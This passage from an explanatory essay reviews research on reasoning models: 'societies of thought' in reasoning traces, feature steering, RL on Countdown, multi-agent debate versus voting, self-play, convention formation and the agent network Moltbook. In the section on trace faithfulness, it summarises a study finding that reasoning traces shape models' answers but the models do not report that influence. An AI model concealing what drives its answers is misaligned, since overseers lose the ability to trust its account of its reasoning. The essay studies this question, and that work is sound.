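| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | The number of correct answers |

The fitted line shows why it matters that these objectives are applied one after another. Suppose gradient descent has brought w to 2, and an engineer then switches to data whose best slope is 3. If each step again halves the remaining distance, w reaches 2.75 after two steps, a value that minimises neither error. A theorist could say it minimises a weighted sum of the two, with a quarter of the weight on the old error and three-quarters on the new. But one more step would change those weights to an eighth and seven-eighths, so the weights only reflect when the engineer stopped. Each stage of training is optimisation, but we can't assume that the finished model has any one of the four objectives, or a fixed mixture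 of them.

### Many voices in one reasoning trace

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) argues that reasoning models do better partly because their traces simulate a conversation between different perspectives, which it calls a *society of thought*. For example, when one model had to rewrite "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", its trace seemed to contain seven voices. One proposed alternatives, and another objected that the word "deep-seated" added an idea the original lacked.

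The researchers collected traces for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same starting points. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted conversational behaviours in each trace. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of traces that showed each behaviour more than once. The comparison adjusts for the problem and for the length of the trace, since any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer trace.

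| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B over Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

These behaviours were rare in all the ordinary models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. The behaviours were more common on harder problems. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent reading on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the published charts that traces contained an average of 2.9 perspectives for reasoning models and 1.4 for ordinary ones.

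These counts depend on the judge. Kim and colleagues checked it against a human rater and a second language model and found fairly good agreement. They also gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can separate voices when several people really are speaking, but it is weaker evidence that a trace contains several voices, because a single person who thinks aloud and changes their mind might produce much the same text.

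### Turning up surprise

To test whether conversation helps a model reason, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. From 32,768 features, they chose one that is active on words such as "Oh!" and occurs mostly in conversation. While the model played Countdown, they added this feature to, or subtracted it from, the model's activity at every token.

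In Countdown, the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The unmodified model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles. Adding the pattern raised the share solved to 54.8%, and subtracting the pattern lowered it to 23.8%. Adding the pattern also produced more questions, more conflict between perspectives and more shifts of approach.

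That is a large effect from one intervention, but the researchers picked the feature by hand from a list of candidates. When they picked features at random, steering a conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than steering a non-conversational one. So conversational features seem to help in general, but most of the gain came from something specific to this feature.

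*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the better reasoning may not have come from the dialogue, because the experiment can't rule out an unknown internal process that produces both. Checking is one candidate, since a person working alone might also say "Oh!" on noticing a mistake, and the altered model checked its results about six more times per trace. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only part of the gain, but the estimate relies on a statistical model of which behaviour causes which.

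### Rewarding only the right answer

The training experiments are better evidence, because the researchers controlled what the models learned from. Kim and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and trained it on Countdown by reinforcement learning. The reward was:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

The accuracy score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the format score was 1 if the model marked off its working and its answer properly. A wrong answer in the right format earned a total reward of 0.1, and the model received no reward for dialogue.

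Over 250 steps of training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and answers and conflicts between perspectives became more common. At step 40 the model worked through combinations mechanically. By step 120 the judge identified two voices, one methodical and one more exploratory, and the word "we" had begun to appear in the trace. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

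Kim and colleagues then tested whether training the model on dialogue first would speed up this learning. Before reinforcement learning, they trained one copy of the model on about 500 worked solutions written as conversations between two, three or four characters, and another copy on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice.

| Countdown accuracy | After dialogue | After monologue |
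|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

According to the LessWrong reading, the unprimed Qwen model had reached about 6% by step 40, which put it 32 points behind the dialogue model and 22 points behind the monologue model. Most of the dialogue model's early advantage therefore came from seeing worked solutions of any kind.

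The remaining 10 points may be due to seeing more mistakes corrected rather than to having several voices. In the examples Kim and colleagues print, the characters in the dialogue try 5 × 4 = 20, notice that this isn't 32, and recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the answer. If the rest of the data are similar, the dialogue model saw more examples of how to recover from a mistake. A useful control would be a monologue that makes and corrects the same mistakes.

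The advantage was also temporary in Qwen. The unprimed model eventually caught up, and the dialogue and monologue versions ended at almost the same accuracy, while a large gap remained between the two versions of Llama. Dialogue therefore sped up learning in both models but was not necessary for good final performance in Qwen. Both models were very small by current standards, and Countdown is a narrow task.

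Kim and colleagues report that practice with Countdown dialogues also helped a model learn to identify false political headlines. But they compared this model with one that had no such practice, rather than one that had practised with monologues, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* likewise reports only that models primed with dialogue improve faster than unprimed models, and omits the comparison with monologue.

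Outsiders can repeat the training experiments, but they cannot repeat the comparison of traces on the strongest models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces.

### Whether the trace does the reasoning

A conversation in the trace can help a model reason only if the trace affects the answer. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that cast doubt on whether it does. In 2025 Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A 2024 paper from New York University found that strings of dots could replace readable traces. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley estimated that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some models' traces had minimal effect on the answer.

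*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether reasoning traces influence answers by inserting a hint into the traces of three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The researchers generated 45,000 responses to 50 queries and measured how often an expected element disappeared from the answer. They concluded that traces do shape outputs, but that the models fail to report the influence.

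These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. A trace can contain many useless steps and still include one that changes the answer. But they do mean that we can't read a model's method directly from its trace. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* offers three explanations that fit Kim and colleagues' evidence:

- The model has learned that certain turns of phrase are useful, and these happen to resemble conversation.
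- The model represents several reasoners internally, and they exchange ideas.
- The model forms several hypotheses internally, and the process of combining them produces text that looks like a conversation.

Only the second comes close to Minsky's or Shaw's picture of the mind. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

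### Why both sides can claim the result

A defender of single objectives would see Kim and colleagues' training experiment as an unusually clear success. The researchers trained the model to raise one number, and conversational behaviour increased because it helped to do so. This is how Silver and colleagues expect abilities to arise. On this view, the voices need not have aims of their own, any more than a squirrel's memory does.

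A pluralist can reply that optimisation produced dialogue. Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, credit "optimization pressure alone" for the rediscovery that good reasoning is a social process. On this view, the reward explains why the voices appeared, but a model of how the system reasons should still describe them.

Both claims can be true, because one is about training and the other is about the trained system. The experiment would count against pluralism only if pluralism ruled out a single objective producing many perspectives, and against the single-objective view only if that view required the trained system to reason from a single perspective.

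Another difficulty for the pluralist's reply is that the model had learned to predict a vast amount of human text, including arguments and conversations, before any reinforcement learning. The reward may have selected dialogue because the model already had the habit, rather than because dialogue is the best way to reason. Researchers could test this by training a model on text without conversations and then rewarding it for correct answers. If dialogue still appeared, that would be much stronger evidence that reasoning is inherently social.

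In the model trained only for accuracy and format, reconciliation between the voices' views barely increased. Kim and colleagues take this to suggest that approaches competed instead of working together. The result fits a search that tries one option after another better than it fits the idea that understanding comes from perspectives adjusting to each other. But reconciliation was more common in the large reasoning models, so this small model may be unrepresentative, and a number puzzle leaves little to reconcile.

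### Debate and its price

If simulated voices help one model, separate models might do better by debating. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Yilun Du and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, and revise their own. On 100 school mathematics problems, three copies that debated for two rounds got 85% right, compared with 77% for one copy answering once.

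But the debaters also wrote more answers. A simpler way to use extra answers, without any exchange of reasons, is to ask one model repeatedly and take the most common reply. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of three answers is then right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, and the majority of nine with probability about 0.73.

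In Du and colleagues' experiment, a vote among three separate answers got 81% of the problems right, only four percentage points below debate. The debaters wrote at least six answers for each problem, so a fair comparison would include as many answers in the vote.

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested five multi-agent debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they often failed to beat repeated sampling from one model, even when they used more computation. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that voting accounted for most of the gains attributed to debate.

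The second paper also offers an explanation. Suppose two of three debaters have the right answer, and each of the three then adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly its own. Each now has a 2/3 chance of being right, so on average two are still right. Debate changes who holds which answer but doesn't, on average, make the right one more common. To do better, debaters must be more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones.

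People solving the four-card problem seem to meet this condition, since one person with the right answer nearly always persuades the others. Language models meet it less reliably. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate can lower accuracy, because models often give up correct answers to agree with their peers. The children in Tudge's balance-beam study had similar trouble.

A group of agents can still be worth using if its members differ or can divide the work. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* found that debate improved when the debaters were different models rather than copies of one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents and groups with matched budgets. A group with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, where members could work on separate parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last,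 every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

More conversation isn't always better. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites recent work that links dense communication between models to settling on scientific ideas too early. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that models did worse on reasoning tasks within a dialogue than on the same tasks outside one. In one comparison, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did worse in dialogue on all eight tasks, and its accuracy on one of them fell from 91% to 25%. The models were talking with a user rather than debating, but the result shows that a conversational setting can lower performance.

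*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) argues that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a single "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. The evaluations don't contradict this, because they test groups of practical size rather than unlimited size. But they undermine the functional claim that exchange is generally the best way to reason, at least for copies of one model. When copies share the same training and information, exchange may add little beyond what another attempt would.

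### Opponents as teachers

Other agents can also contribute by making a task harder. In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did. This suits reinforcement learning because an agent learns most from a reward when the result is uncertain. If it wins every game, all its moves earn the same reward, so it can't tell which were better. When a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. The variance is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only 0.0475 against one the agent beats 95% of the time. Copies stay equal opponents because they improve with the agent, so nobody has to design a series of harder tasks.

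In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters by having it play Kuhn poker against itself. In this tiny version of poker, two players each receive one of three cards and then bet or pass. The model trained on no mathematics problems, but *SPIRAL* reports gains of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. Imitating 25,000 games by expert players helped less. The researchers suggest that the model learned habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values, which are useful in both poker and mathematics.

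A model rewarded for winning at poker developed abilities that nobody had rewarded, which is good evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The result also shows why an account of learning that considers only one learner may be incomplete. The reward for winning stayed the same while the opponent changed, so the model faced what Ferrarotti and colleagues call a constantly shifting environment.

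A player that learns to beat its latest opponent may not improve overall. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper will have to return to rock once the opponent learns scissors. For this reason, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, against a league that included many of its earlier versions. Each player still maximised a reward, but the engineers also had to design the population of opponents.

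Learning from others can also arise without a special objective for it. Ferrarotti and colleagues review experiments in which ordinary reinforcement learning agents came to copy an expert because doing so brought more reward. In one case, agents acquired skills they did not learn alone, but only after researchers chose suitable environments and added a second objective, predicting what would happen next. A single reward may therefore not be enough to produce this kind of learning in practice.

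### Models that agree on names

When people play reference games, they soon replace long descriptions with short ones. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi (2024, *Talk Less, Interact Better*) gave a similar task to models that process both text and images. Some models could follow a partner's descriptions as they got shorter. But when the models described the pictures, they did not spontaneously shorten their descriptions, and only some did so even with very explicit instructions.

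Probably nothing in their training had rewarded it. In the optimiser's model of conversation, the director drops words to save effort, but effort doesn't matter to a language model's training unless someone includes it in the objective. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Hua, Wang and Artzi trained models on examples of people shortening repeated references, which improved the models' ability to do the same. This suggests that ordinary training produces a good literary speaker, in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's sense, more readily than a good partner. But the models in the first study are now old, so its result may not hold for current ones.

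Language models can form conventions when the task rewards agreement. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models at random from a population. Each model in a pair chose a name from a list, and both scored points if they chose the same one. The models could remember only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them that they belonged to a larger population, but the whole population came to use one name.

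The models settled on some names more often than others, even when individual models showed no preference between them at the start. The bias emerged as the models responded to each other, so testing one model alone would not have revealed it. This is good evidence for Dingemanse and colleagues' advice to study interaction directly. The task is a potential game, like the human reference game, so the result is not evidence against single objectives.

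A convention is also much less than understanding. The models learned which name to choose, not what the name referred to or why a partner saw something differently. Ferrarotti and colleagues' definition of an interactive learning system makes it easier to see what each part contributes:

hᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(eᵢ, dᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the internal state of learner i, fᵢ is its learning rule, eᵢ is what it observes in the environment, and dᵢ is what it receives from other learners, which depends on every learner's state at the previous step. In the naming game, the learning rule makes a model favour names that have worked, and exchanges between models turn small chance differences into a shared choice. Under this definition, the learning rule need not optimise anything, though every learner could still be optimising something.

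### A society of AI agents

The models in these experiments had to interact, whereas agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, could choose whether to. Moltbook registered 1.6 million agents. Lu and colleagues analysed 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments by the 174,458 that were active, and found that 93.5% of posts received no reply.

The conversations that did occur were very unequal. The table compares Moltbook with Reddit and face-to-face contact among 403 people at an event. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly participation is spread across the network, from 0 if everyone takes part equally to nearly 1 if a few members dominate. The balance score measures how equally people or agents take part within a group, and a higher score means more equal participation.

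| Network | Gini coefficient | Balance within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 0.863 | 0.413 |
| Reddit | 0.205 | 0.524 |
| Face-to-face contact | 0.371 | 0.691 |

In a typical thread on Moltbook, many agents commented on a prominent agent's post without responding to each other. Lu and colleagues conclude that the network's structure, rather than the agents' ability, prevents collective behaviour.

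Moltbook is a poor example of the plural intelligence that Evans and colleagues expect, though they describe it only as an embryonic glimpse of the future. Simply putting many capable models in one place did not produce much discussion. But Moltbook wasn't a clean test of independent agents. About 35% of the profiles that Lu and colleagues examined had verified accounts on X (formerly Twitter), which suggests human operators. Two-thirds of the agents also showed at least one sign of belonging to a coordinated set of puppet accounts. Removing the flagged agents left participation very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.781.

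Lu and colleagues also ran 1,040 simulations of simple agents to test how a norm spreads. When agents met in pairs, a norm that 5% of them held at the start spread to about 91%. When they met in threes and followed the majority, the norm almost died out if 5% held it at the start, but spread to 97% if 15% did.

A minority has more trouble starting to spread a norm in groups of three than in pairs. If an agent switches only when both of its partners hold the norm, and 5% of agents hold it, the chance that both partners do is 0.05², or 0.25%. If 15% hold it, the chance is 2.25%. The pattern of interaction can therefore determine whether a norm spreads. Because the norm spread more easily in pairs, the simulations don't show that richer group discussion always helps. They also measure whether agents adopt the same norm, not whether they solve problems together.

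In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues placed 22 language models in networks of fixed shapes. Because the researchers chose which agents could communicate, the measures of network structure were almost the same for every model, but the models' behaviour varied. Under identical conditions, almost none of the agents running one model adopted the norm, while almost all of those running two others did. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network matters instead of the individual. To predict whether a norm would spread, we would need to know both which agents communicate and how each model responds to the messages it receives.
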